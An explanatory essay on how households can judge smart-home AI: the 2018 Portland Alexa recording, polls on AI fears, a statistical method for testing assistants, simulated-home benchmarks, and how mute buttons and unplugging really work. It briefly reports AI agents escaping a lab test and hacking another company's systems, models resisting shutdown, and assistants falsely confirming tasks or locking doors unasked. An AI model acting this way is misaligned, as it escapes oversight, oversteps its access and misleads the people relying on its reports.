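Readers have less reason to discount news reports than films, because the reports concern real events. Kelley and colleagues cite an analysis of articles from the *New York Times* and associated content that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over the years. The reports that raise doubts about control cover either products in people's homes or experimental AI in laboratories.

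A well-known household case took place in Portland, Oregon, in May 2018. In *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, Pullen (2018) recounts that one of her husband's employees called a woman who gave her name as Danielle and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately. The employee had received a recording of a private conversation about hardwood floors that she and her husband had had at home.

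Amazon attributed the incident to a series of mishearings, according to DW's *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation* (2018). The Echo mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and began to listen for a request. It then mistook something else for "send message" and asked aloud, "To whom?" The couple kept talking, and the software matched part of what they said to a name in their contact list. It asked aloud whether to send the message to that person and heard more of their conversation as "right".

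Amazon called this chain of events unlikely, and that may well be true. But DW also cites a forecast that more than 60 million Americans would use a smart speaker at least once a month that year. With so many users, even a very rare error will happen to someone, and that person may end up on the news. Readers can learn from a single report that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is to happen in their own home.

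Owners who read the story can still learn how the failure happens, which is useful because their own speaker may work the same way. The wake word is not a reliable barrier, as the parents who accidentally deleted a kitchen timer also discovered. A spoken confirmation protects people only if they notice it. Owners can check whether their assistant can message contacts, and whether they would hear it ask for confirmation from across the room.

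Danielle told a local television station, "I'm never plugging that device in again, because I can't trust it." The family unplugged the devices, which they had used throughout the house to control heating, lights and security, even though the fault was in sending messages. It is harder to say how the story affected people who only read about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, invited readers to imagine how uncomfortable millions of owners must feel, but that was a guess.

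### Laboratory agents that broke into outside systems

The incidents of 2026 were more serious, but they happened much further from the home. As The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Some researchers have also reported that AI models resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but critics say ambiguous instructions explain the results.

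Little of this applies directly to a thermostat. The agents were working on a test in which they had the means to attack other computers. A thermostat that can only raise or lower the temperature has no such means, however capable its model is. A general home assistant can do more if its owner has connected it to a door lock, a shopping account and a list of contacts. For a household, the important thing is what a device can access or control, and a news report about a laboratory doesn't cover that.

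The delay before anyone noticed is more relevant to households, because they rely on vendors to spot misbehaviour on servers they can't see. If companies with security staff can miss for a while what AI agents are doing, an owner has good reason to ask how the maker of a speaker would notice a problem and whether it would tell its customers. In Portland, the household heard about the recording from an employee who happened to receive it.

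| | The Echo in Portland, 2018 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happened | In a family's home, on a product in ordinary use | In a controlled test, and then in another company's systems |
| What went wrong | The speaker misheard background conversation four times | Agents left the test and hacked into outside computers |
| Who noticed | The employee who received the recording | Neither company at first |
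| What a household can check | Whether its own speaker can send messages, and whether anyone would hear it ask | Which accounts and devices its assistant can reach, and how the vendor reports problems |

### What the polls measured

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI, but the questions differ so much that it matters which one people answered. A YouGov poll from October 2025, described by Android Central, included statements about how AI might develop. A few weeks before the summer's events, the American magazine The Argument (2026) asked voters about human extinction. Two polls followed in September, one by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos and the other reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on human control of AI, reported in the Los Angeles Times'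 *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, in Android Central | 1,770 US adults, 23–27 October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" | 61% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
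| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, four days ending 20 September 2026 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
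| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | US adults, published October 2026 | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important |

The number of people Quinnipiac interviewed also appears in Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The interview dates come from Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet, whose *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* also gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

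In June, 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, and in September, 73% were concerned about human survival. These are answers to different questions, so the table does not show a rising trend. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. The question about human control comes closest to measuring a fear of losing it, but someone may call control important without expecting to lose it. Respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers.

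Questions that pollsters repeat are better evidence of change, and the answers to these moved little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March, but a three-point rise between polls of this size could be chance. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, which is more relevant to the home than a question about extinction. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its March poll, taken before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

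Opinions didn't move even though 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People may have already made up their minds about AI in daily life, or seen no connection between daily life and what happens in laboratories. Lakshya Jain of The Argument similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see the impact in their own lives. In his poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without treating AI as a priority.

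People also distinguish between the machine and those who use it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The equivalent worry at home would be more about a stranger, a vendor or a former partner with access to the camera than about the camera acting autonomously.

None of these polls or film studies measured whether a story changed anyone's judgement of a device in their own home. The polls also didn't show a news report to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with everyone else's, as a survey experiment would. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The topics it lists include healthcare, security, education and self-driving cars, but not home devices.

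Their review also gives reason not to fill the gap with general polls, because attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for. People who welcome it in medical diagnosis may object to it in surveillance, and a home contains both kinds of use, such as a thermostat and an indoor camera. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 survey that found people uncomfortable with AI that seemed autonomous or intrusive, including smart locks. Someone could love their thermostat and never want to buy such a lock, and a single answer about "AI" in a telephone or online poll would not show that difference.

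### How these stories can mislead

Machines in films usually escape control because they have a motive, but the ordinary failures of home devices have none. An assistant confuses morning with evening, a link between two accounts expires, or a fan runs all night after the assistant cheerfully agreed to turn it off. Someone watching for the hostility shown in films like *The Terminator* will find none and may conclude that all is well, although an assistant's friendly voice is no evidence that the heater will go off at ten.

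Stories can also make machines seem more independent than they are. Biały and colleagues describe a survey of 264 visitors to an American state fair in which 88% wrongly believed that surgical robots already operate autonomously in standard practice. The visitors weren't asked where they got the idea, so films may or may not be to blame. A remote operator may likewise be steering a household robot, and people who assume it is acting by itself won't think to ask who is watching.

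Fear can also turn into resignation. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* when talking about AI and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He may be right about where the technology is heading, which is what he was discussing, but someone who felt the same about their own thermostat would be making the grandfather's mistake.

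How often this happens is unknown. The link between film villains and expecting a threat was weak in the German survey, and it concerned robots in society, not appliances. Most people probably don't see a stuck robot vacuum as a threat. The claim that stories mislead people is plausible, but it rests mainly on how poorly their plots match the ways devices really fail.

### How they can prompt useful questions

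A story can be wrong about the likely cause of a problem and still lead someone to the right precaution. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 refuses to open a door for an astronaut outside the ship. A viewer might then wonder whether a front door with a smart lock also has an ordinary key, even without believing that the lock would keep anyone out through malice. The key would help just as much if an assistant locked the door unasked, as IoTGPT did.

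After the reports of the 2018 recording and an earlier fault that made some Google Home Mini speakers record constantly, DW noted that some manufacturers were responding to privacy concerns by adding physical switches for cameras and microphones. Public unease may therefore have helped give households a control they can use without trusting the software. This depends on the switch actually cutting power to the sensor, which households would need to check on the particular device.

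The news from laboratories is more useful as a reason to question vendors. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The same distrust makes sense when buying a smart speaker, although the poll questions weren't about speakers. A wary shopper will want to know who has tested the product, how long it will receive updates and how the company tells customers about faults.

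People can worry about AI and still use it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and tests. She also wants stronger protection for children and for privacy. One person can't show how common this position is, but it is consistent, and it would make sense at home too, where a family could keep the smart lights but leave the camera out of the bedroom.

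A story's effect probably depends largely on whether it gives its audience something to do. Readers of the Portland story could mute a microphone or turn off a messaging feature the same evening. Reports about human extinction give a household no such task, and people can hear them for months without looking at their settings. A report about laboratory agents becomes useful at home when someone turns it into a question about their own assistant, such as whether it can buy things or unlock the door without permission.

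## Testing whether the system does what it is told

A household can find out how reliable its assistant is by giving it a planned set of requests and checking what the devices do. Everyday use is a less accurate guide, because people remember the failures that annoyed them, such as a lamp that didn't respond, and may never learn about others, such as a fan that ran while they slept. A planned test needs a sheet of paper and a few minutes a day for a couple of weeks.

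### Choosing what to ask

The list of test requests should start with the five or ten that the household relies on, such as turning the bedroom heater off at ten, locking the front door and setting the morning alarm. It should also include some vague requests and some that the home can't fulfil.

In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) sort commands into three kinds, which help in writing such a list. A direct command names the device and the action. An indirect one describes a situation, such as "The room is too hot". An ambiguous one, such as "I want to relax", depends on what the person likes. Their assistant, which runs on a small language model on a cheap computer, got 86.7% of direct commands right in a test home with 12 devices, so even the simplest requests are worth testing.

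Impossible requests show whether an assistant admits that it can't do something. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated home for testing language models, includes them in all six of its request types, and a model passes them only if it recognises the problem and explains it. Requests that mix possible and impossible instructions are harder still. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports that the best model got only 38% of these right on HomeBench, another set of test tasks.

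| Kind of request | Example | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Turn off the bedroom heater" | The heater turns off and nothing else changes |
| Timed | "Turn the bedroom heater off at ten" | The heater is on at 9:55 and off at 10:05 |
| Indirect | "The bedroom is too hot" | The heating goes down, or the assistant asks what to change |
| Ambiguous | "I want to relax" | The assistant asks, or does something the speaker is happy with |
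| Impossible | "Turn on the bedroom air conditioner", in a home without one | The assistant explains that there isn't one, and nothing changes |
| Mixed | "Turn off the bedroom lamp and the air conditioner" | The lamp turns off and the assistant mentions the missing air conditioner |

### Running the test

Everyone who uses the assistant should help test it, in their own words and from the places where they normally speak. An assistant may work well for the main account holder in the kitchen and badly for a child on the stairs. Households that speak more than one language should test each language. In September 2026 some smart lights with non-English names stopped responding to voice commands in Google Home, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*.

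It is better to repeat each request on several days, at different times, than to ask ten times in a row. After each one, someone should look at the device itself and write down the date, the speaker, the wording and the result:

- Right: the device did what the person asked, and nothing else changed.
- Wrong: nothing happened, or the wrong device or setting changed.
- Partial: some of the request worked, such as three lights out of four.
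- Falsely reported as done: the assistant confirmed something that didn't happen.

A refusal is right only when the request is impossible. False reports of success need their own category because they leave people believing the task was done. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* relays a user's complaint that Alexa+, when asked to turn off a light in ten minutes, kept creating and confirming a one-time routine but never scheduled the action.

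A test should count only the first attempt at each request. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a month-long study that recorded 2,552 exchanges between older people and Alexa at home. Speech recognition failed in 154 of them, and asking again straight away solved the problem only 32% of the time. A household that records only whether the lamp eventually came on will miss most of these failures. The participants also used the wrong wake word 49 times and left a request unfinished 23 times. These slips aren't the device's fault, but they are worth recording separately because they affect how well the assistant works for the household.

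The test should be safe. For the first few rounds, a lamp can replace the heater on the smart plug, since the command stays the same. A smart lock is best tested with the door open and a key in someone's pocket.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

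(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures a year at that rate, with one request a day |
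|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | 95 |
| 30 | up to 10% | 35 |
| 100 | up to 3% | 11 |
| 300 | up to 1% | 4 |

The first row is slightly below 3/n because the shortcut is less accurate for small n. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%. A device that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of getting through ten trials without a mistake, so a short test can easily miss a real problem. If one of 30 trials fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

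Researchers have the same difficulty. With 250 randomly chosen test requests per model, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez still had a margin of error of 6.2 percentage points. Vendors can measure much smaller differences because they have data from so many homes. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese appliance maker Midea report in *Trust Your Memory* that a new method raised their assistant's task completion rate by 1.34% in a month-long comparison covering millions of user queries. If that means percentage points, a household making 600 requests a month would have about eight more successes. The household couldn't tell this from luck, because successes can easily vary by that much from month to month with the same assistant.

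### Why old and repeated trials count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but trials at home seldom are. They share an internet connection, a vendor's servers and a set of device names, so one fault can affect many requests at once. Younker (2026) reported in *Amazon Alexa was down* that an outage on 23 July 2026 stopped Alexa from connecting with Ring, Amazon's home security brand. A household testing its Ring devices that afternoon might have recorded ten failures with a single cause, and tests finished the day before would not have revealed the problem.

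Failures can also come in spells. SlashGear's *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* quotes a user whose command to dim a light to 10% worked "for ages", suddenly stopped working, then worked again another day. Ten trials in a quarter of an hour would probably have fallen within a single period of working or failing. In the extreme case, where three requests made together always succeed or fail together, thirty trials in groups of three give only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26% instead of 10%. Spreading the trials over several weeks helps, though it doesn't make them fully independent.

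Updates are a further problem, because a clean record from April is evidence only about the software that ran in April. At three trials a day, 300 trials take 100 days, and with an update every couple of weeks the assistant would change about seven times during the test. Google released two updates to Google Home in November 2026. The first, described in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026), changed how Gemini handles complex commands, timers and alarms, all of which are likely to be on a household's list.

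After a major update, such as a new model or a switch to a new assistant, the household should go through the whole list again and restart the count for anything important. Old results still have some value, since the plug, the wiring and the device names haven't changed. One round takes an evening and will reveal a command that has stopped working altogether, but not one that now fails occasionally. The household can use release notes to decide what to test first, but Google warns that it produces its notes with Gemini's help, that they may need correcting, and that new features can take time to reach everyone.

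### Weighing failures by what they could cause

A total score hides the most important difference between failures, which is how serious their consequences are. If a lamp stays off, someone can ask again, but if the front door stays unlocked, anyone can walk in, and the household may not notice until morning. People are forgiving of mistakes that seem reasonable, but those mistakes can be just as dangerous.

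If a family's assistant locks the door every night for 30 nights, its failure rate could still be close to 10%, which would leave the door unlocked about 35 nights a year. To be confident of less than one failure a year, the family would need about 1,100 nights without a failure, or three years, with no updates to the system in that time. No household can run that test, so it is better to check the bolt every night, however good the record. It is also better to check a heater by feeling it, or to unplug it.

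It also matters how a system fails. A lock that ignores a request to open is a nuisance if someone has a key, but one that opens unasked is dangerous. Wrong answers can be as serious as wrong actions. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini voor smart homes zorgt voor verwarring en bugs bij gebruikers* describes a user whose Gemini couldn't tell whether the garage door was open and claimed that there was no camera, although there was one. It would have been worse if Gemini had confidently said that an open door was closed, because the user would have had no reason to check.

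Households can set a different pass mark for each request. Nine successes out of ten may be good enough for a lamp, but a single failure with a lock or a heater is reason enough to stop relying on voice commands for that device, or at least to require confirmation.

### Scores from simulated homes

Researchers can run far more trials than a household could by simulating the home. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from Midea and several universities, tests 13 language models on 1,100 tasks. The simulator tracks every room and device, including a lamp's brightness or an air conditioner's mode. When a model sends a command, the simulator either changes the device or rejects the command as invalid.

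Scoring depends on the type of task. For device control, software compares the final state of the home with the correct one, and the model fails if it has changed anything it shouldn't have. For scheduled actions, the software also checks what would trigger them. Another language model, GPT-5, judges requests for clarification and answers to questions about the home. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 98% of 200 randomly chosen samples.

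In the Direct Reasoning setting, each model receives a full description of the home and must respond in one go. In the other setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices and has to look up the rest. The simplest homes have 5.5 rooms on average, and the complex home has 31 rooms and 135 devices.

Every model discussed in the paper did worse in the complex home, but the paper's text and its full results table give different figures. In the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 95.3% to 83.8% under Direct Reasoning, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. In the table, Gemini fell from 88.9% to 76.8% and Qwen from 59.8% to 33.6%. The table is more credible, because Gemini averaged 83.5% across all homes, which is too low if it scored 83.8% in the hardest one.

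At 20 requests a day, a success rate of 83.8% means about 3.2 failures a day, and 76.8% means about 4.6. The number of failures depends heavily on what people ask for, as Gemini's results in the table show.

| Type of task | Simple homes | Complex home | Expected failures in 20 requests, complex home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, one action | 96.0% | 93.3% | 1.3 |
| Several devices at once | 94.4% | 66.0% | 6.8 |
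| Vague requests | 85.3% | 70.0% | 6.0 |
| Scheduled actions | 77.3% | 56.7% | 8.7 |
| Questions about the home | 94.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 |

Scheduled actions were the weakest type here, as they were for the 18 systems in *SimuHome*. Asking a system to turn a heater off at ten is therefore a harder test than asking it to turn the heater off immediately. In one example from *SMH-Bench*, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The model looked through the sensors and asked a question about them, but never created the rule.

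When a request is vague, a model can make a mistake by acting or by asking for clarification. Under Direct Reasoning, Gemini asked for clarification 33 times when it should have acted, and acted 32 times when it should have asked. A household test should record both kinds of error, because constant questions are tiresome, but an assistant that never asks has to guess what the user wants.

These percentages don't carry over to a real home. The model receives requests as text, so the test leaves out speech recognition errors and background noise. The simulated devices also don't lose their internet connection or stop working because a link between two accounts has expired. A real home is harder in these respects but easier in others. Few homes have 135 devices, and simple commands to one device, which may make up most of a family's requests, account for only 150 of the 1,100 tasks. The products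 also differ from the test, because Google adds its own software around its model and may use a different version. Some of the scores also rest on very few tasks. Gemini got all 20 tasks involving personal preferences right in the complex home, but by the household's own arithmetic this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

### Complaints about routines that used to work

Complaints from owners show what to test, though they can't provide a failure rate. In Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026), a reviewer describes a home where "Turn off all the lights" regularly leaves one or two on. Some controls work one day and fail the next with the answer "That device isn't set up yet". A request for a calendar event "for tomorrow noon" sometimes creates an event with the title "tomorrow noon". The reviewer suspected the internet connection,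 the use of two languages and an early-access programme in turn, and ruled out all three. Language models can't be responsible for all of these failures, since the reviewer has had trouble with Google Home for years and other users complained about the old Assistant as well as Gemini.

Other complaints concern the change of assistant more directly. ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) reports that some users found tasks that had worked reliably with Google Assistant became inconsistent under Gemini. BGR cites an Alexa+ user who now has to repeat the command that turns off the lights in the morning. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, the reviewer asked for a lamp to be set to a certain brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He went back to the old Alexa after a week.

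Several of his readers had the opposite experience. One liked giving several instructions in one sentence, which mostly worked. Another, with a fairly basic smart home, wrote that Alexa+ was slow at first but carried out commands quickly after about five weeks. Unhappy users are also more likely to post.

Google describes the failures as bugs in a product that it is still improving. When Gemini said that it could only translate words, not define them, the company apologised, promised a fix and advised users to say "stop", as quoted in Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026). In April, Google announced that it had refined routines to reduce interference from other smart home commands. Yet in September some routines linked to alarms were failing to run, and Google was again working on a fix, according to Keverenge. The second November update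 fixed two more faults, described in Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (2026). Gemini would sometimes lose track of which lights it had just turned off, or reply that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

Amazon's public statements about Alexa describe its aims. In The Indian Express' *The smart home never quite worked. Now it's getting an AI reboot*, Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, says he wants Alexa+ to remove the need for a "home IT administrator". The columnist who tested it found some parts of the setup faster, but some features didn't work at all. nextpit's *Kunden-Irrsinn* relays complaints about unreliable routines, along with Amazon's position that the new Alexa should become smarter and more efficient in the long term. Long-term improvement doesn't help someone whose routine has already stopped working.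 A household that hears of a fix can put the old command back on its list and see whether it works.

### When the speaker wakes up by itself

An assistant can also act when nobody has asked it to, as the Echo in Portland did. Some wake words are more prone to accidental activation than others. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of "Anne", which is easy to confuse with the very common word "and", while "Anastasia" is much more distinctive. Real error rates also depend on how the vendor built and trained the detector. If the app offers a choice of wake words, a household can try another one.

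In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois and colleagues played television shows next to smart speakers to see what would activate them by accident. The newest figures come from *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), which uses 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. People labelled 1,309 of them, or 36%, as unintentional. The share in ordinary homes may be different, because the data come from a private collection and researchers need plenty of accidental activations to test a filter. The figure also doesn't show how often a speaker activates in a day, because it counts activations and not hours of listening.

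*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* found that accidental activations of Alexa were rare, at 15 in 2,552 exchanges. The participants reacted to only 40% of them, so people's memories are not a reliable measure of how often accidental activations happen.

A household can run its own version of the television experiment by leaving a talk show on near the speaker and noting each time its light comes on. The 3/n rule applies, with hours in place of trials. Ten hours without an activation rule out only rates above about 0.3 an hour, or roughly one every three hours and twenty minutes. The result applies only to that programme at that volume, and a dinner with six guests may cause more activations.

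Vendors can reduce accidental activations by adding a second check on the audio a device picks up. The filter in *Not All Speech Is Intent* silently discards apparent requests that it classifies as unintentional. Google announced in June 2026 that Gemini had become better at ignoring background speech. A stricter filter may also discard real requests, leaving the person speaking with no response and no explanation. After such an update, it makes sense to count ignored requests as well as unwanted activations, because reducing one may have increased the other.

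## Checking that it can be overridden, muted and switched off

A household can tolerate more mistakes from a device that it can reliably stop. Most home AI systems offer several ways to stop them, which differ mainly in how many things have to work. A spoken "stop" depends on the microphone, the speech recognition, the link to the device and usually the vendor's servers, while pulling the plug requires only a reachable socket. If the fault is in the software, a stop that relies on the same software may fail too.

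### From a spoken command to the plug

The methods below are listed roughly by how much they depend on other things, from most to least, except for the internet connection, which works differently.

| Way to stop | What it stops | What it leaves running | How to test it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | The current action, such as music or a cleaning run | The microphone and any schedules | Say it from the next room with music playing | Silence, or an "OK" while the device carries on |
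| App | One device, routine or schedule | The device's power and sensors, and schedules in other apps | Use a second person's phone, away from the home Wi-Fi | The app shows "off" while the device is on |
| Software button on the device | Whatever function the software links to the button | The processor, the network connection and sometimes the sensor | Press it in the middle of a task | A light changes but nothing else does |
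| Physical disconnect for a sensor, such as a camera shutter | What that sensor can pick up | Other sensors, motors and loudspeakers | Close the shutter and look at the picture in the app | Some of the picture or sound still gets through |
| Plug or battery | Everything inside that device | Other devices that it has switched on | Cut the power and watch, then restore it | A backup battery keeps it going, or it starts by itself when power returns |
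| Home internet connection | Remote commands and live uploads | Motors, heating elements and local recording | Disconnect it and try every control | The device keeps its last setting and ignores its own buttons |

Cutting the internet connection stops the vendor's servers from controlling a device, but it can also disable the household's own controls, and it still leaves the motor or heating element powered. Some alarms and cameras have their own mobile connection, so switching off the router doesn't disconnect them.

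Every method stops only part of a system. If someone unplugs the speaker that switched on the bedroom heater, the heater stays on, because the smart plug has already carried out the command. To stop the heat, they have to unplug the heater.

A stop is best tested while the device is running, since pausing an idle robot vacuum shows little about whether the button will stop a moving one. Everyone in the household should try it, including people without the app. The first three methods need retesting after a major update, but pulling the plug doesn't, because no update can change its effect. As with other commands, ten successes in a row are too few to rely on a spoken stop for anything that produces heat or moves near a child.

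### What a mute button does

A mute button on a speaker can work in software or hardware. With a software mute, the button sends a signal to the processor, and a program then ignores the sound from the microphone. The microphone still has power and still produces a signal, so a fault, an update or an intruder could make the program use it again. With a hardware mute, the button disconnects the microphone's power or its signal wire. No program can then receive sound from the microphone unless software can reconnect it. In some designs the button triggers an electronic switch, so the protection depends on what else can operate that switch.

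Both kinds of mute feel the same to the person pressing the button. Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018) note in *Blackout and Obfuscator* that manufacturers say the button deactivates the microphone, and that users have to trust how the manufacturer built it.

Even opening the case may not show whether a mute button cuts the microphone's power or only triggers a program. In *Making Privacy Graspable*, Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues (2019) soldered one wire to the contact of an Amazon Echo Dot's mute button and another to its red status light, so that a small computer could trigger the button and read whether the speaker was muted. The modification showed that other electronics could imitate the button's signal on that model, but not how the Echo responded to the signal.

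They made these changes to build the Privacy Hat, an object that mutes a speaker when someone places it on top. The hat looks like a physical barrier, but a sensor detects it and the small computer triggers the ordinary mute button. Four people who had used an Echo at home told Tiefenau and colleagues that they preferred a hat that covered the whole speaker, because it would feel more secure. A larger hat would mute the speaker in the same way, so users would feel more in control without having any more control.

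### What the light proves

When someone mutes an Echo Dot, its ring turns red. The red light alone doesn't prove that the microphone is off. If a program controls the light, it could show red while the microphone is working. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of attackers suppressing the light on a laptop's webcam so that the camera could film without any visible sign.

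A light is better evidence when the wiring prevents it from giving a false signal. A camera's light can share the sensor's power supply, so that the sensor can't get power unless the light does too. A mute light has to come on when the microphone is off, so a two-position switch could send current to either the microphone or the light, but never both. Households can't see this wiring, so they need a description from the manufacturer, and preferably confirmation from someone who has taken the device apart.

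People can still test the mute at home by muting the speaker, standing a metre away and saying the wake word several times. If the speaker answers, the mute has failed. Silence doesn't prove that the mute works, because a program could in principle keep recording without answering. Looking at the speaker's network traffic can add some evidence. Unplugging a muted speaker and plugging it back in also shows whether it stays muted after a restart.

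### Why people unplug instead

People have doubted mute buttons for almost as long as smart speakers have existed. Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati analysed 31,235 online reviews of the Amazon Echo for *What's up with Privacy?* (2017) and found "unplug" and "unplugged" among the words most closely associated with "privacy issues".

In a more recent study, *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 13 men and three women in Riyadh and Jeddah, aged 18 to 55, what they do at home with their Alexa or Google speakers. Participants received a kit designed for a week of use. They marked on a map of their home where the speakers stood and where they felt their privacy was at risk, kept a diary, and wrote down how they would react to situations such as a speaker starting up during a private conversation. The researchers then interviewed each of them for about 35 minutes in August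 and September 2024.

Muting and unplugging were both common. One woman always muted her speaker when she didn't need it. Another didn't trust the mute button and unplugged the speaker instead. One man would press mute if he had something to hide, or unplug the speaker "to make sure that it will not work". Another said his first solution was to unplug the speaker, and he sometimes ignored the mute button. About half of the participants had checked logs or changed settings, while the others didn't know about these options or found them frustrating. One complained there were too many choices.

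These accounts show that some people prefer a method they understand, unplugging the speaker, to one the manufacturer recommends. Because the accounts are self-reported, they don't show how often people do this. Unplugging is a sound choice because a mains-powered speaker without a battery can't record when it has no electricity, whatever its software does.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared muting with cutting the power by taking equipment into 24 homes near an American university. They interviewed 30 people aged 12 to 67, in two rounds ten months apart. Each household tried three ways to stop a speaker from listening:

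- the speaker's own mute button
- Blackout, called PowerCut in a later version of the paper, an ordinary remote-controlled socket that cut the speaker's power from up to 30 metres away
- Obfuscator, a device hidden in a candle holder that drowned out the microphone with ultrasound, which people can't hear

All participants found the mute button the least convenient, because they had to walk over to the speaker. They also trusted the two added devices more than the built-in button, partly because the speaker's manufacturer hadn't made them and neither was connected to a network. One participant suggested that a competitor of that manufacturer should develop such products.

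The lights on the equipment caused confusion. Blackout glowed red when the speaker had power, and participants took the color to mean that something was broken. A red ring on an Echo Dot means that its microphone is off, so in a room with both devices, red would have opposite meanings on the socket and the speaker. Some participants never noticed the lights. A household that uses several devices may want to label each light with its meaning.

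The visits lasted about 90 minutes, so they captured first impressions. The researchers didn't measure how well each method protected privacy or leave the equipment in homes to see whether people would keep using it.

### Controls with a visible effect

Unplugging a device is convincing because people can see how it works. Do and colleagues argue that designers should make privacy controls just as easy to understand. A person should be able to change a sensor's state by hand and see that it has changed, and the sensor should switch off when they have finished using it.

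One of their examples is Candid Mic, a light-powered wireless microphone in a case that opens like a clam. The wire from the power source to the recording electronics runs visibly through the hinge, and closing the case breaks the connection. An indicator is green when the electronics have power and magenta when they don't. The voltage itself changes the material's color, so no software controls the display. In an experiment with 16 people who were worried about secret recording, participants trusted Candid Mic more than an ordinary smart speaker, mainly because they could see the disconnection.

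Most people who cover their webcam by hand report forgetting to cover it again after a call. The Smart Webcam Cover from Do and colleagues uses a film that turns opaque when the camera's light goes off, and the user has to press a button to make it transparent again. Twenty people who already used webcam covers tried it and trusted it more than a manual cover because they no longer had to remember to cover the camera.

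The webcam experiment dates from 2021 and the microphone experiment from 2023, and the 2026 paper brings them together under one set of principles. Both experiments measured trust, which can rise without good reason, as the settings for social media feeds showed. People had better grounds for trust here, because a participant who sees a gap in the microphone's only power line knows that it has no power, which a red ring can't confirm. But neither prototype is a product that households can buy.

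### Whether unplugging can last as a habit

Unplugging a speaker is a nuisance, and many people would probably stop doing it after a week or two. The speaker has to restart before anyone can use it again, which one participant in the American homes called "especially irritating". Others said checking whether the speaker was on before every request would defeat the purpose of owning one. A man in the Saudi study kept his speaker in the bedroom because he didn't want it on in shared rooms and found it inconvenient to keep turning it on and off.

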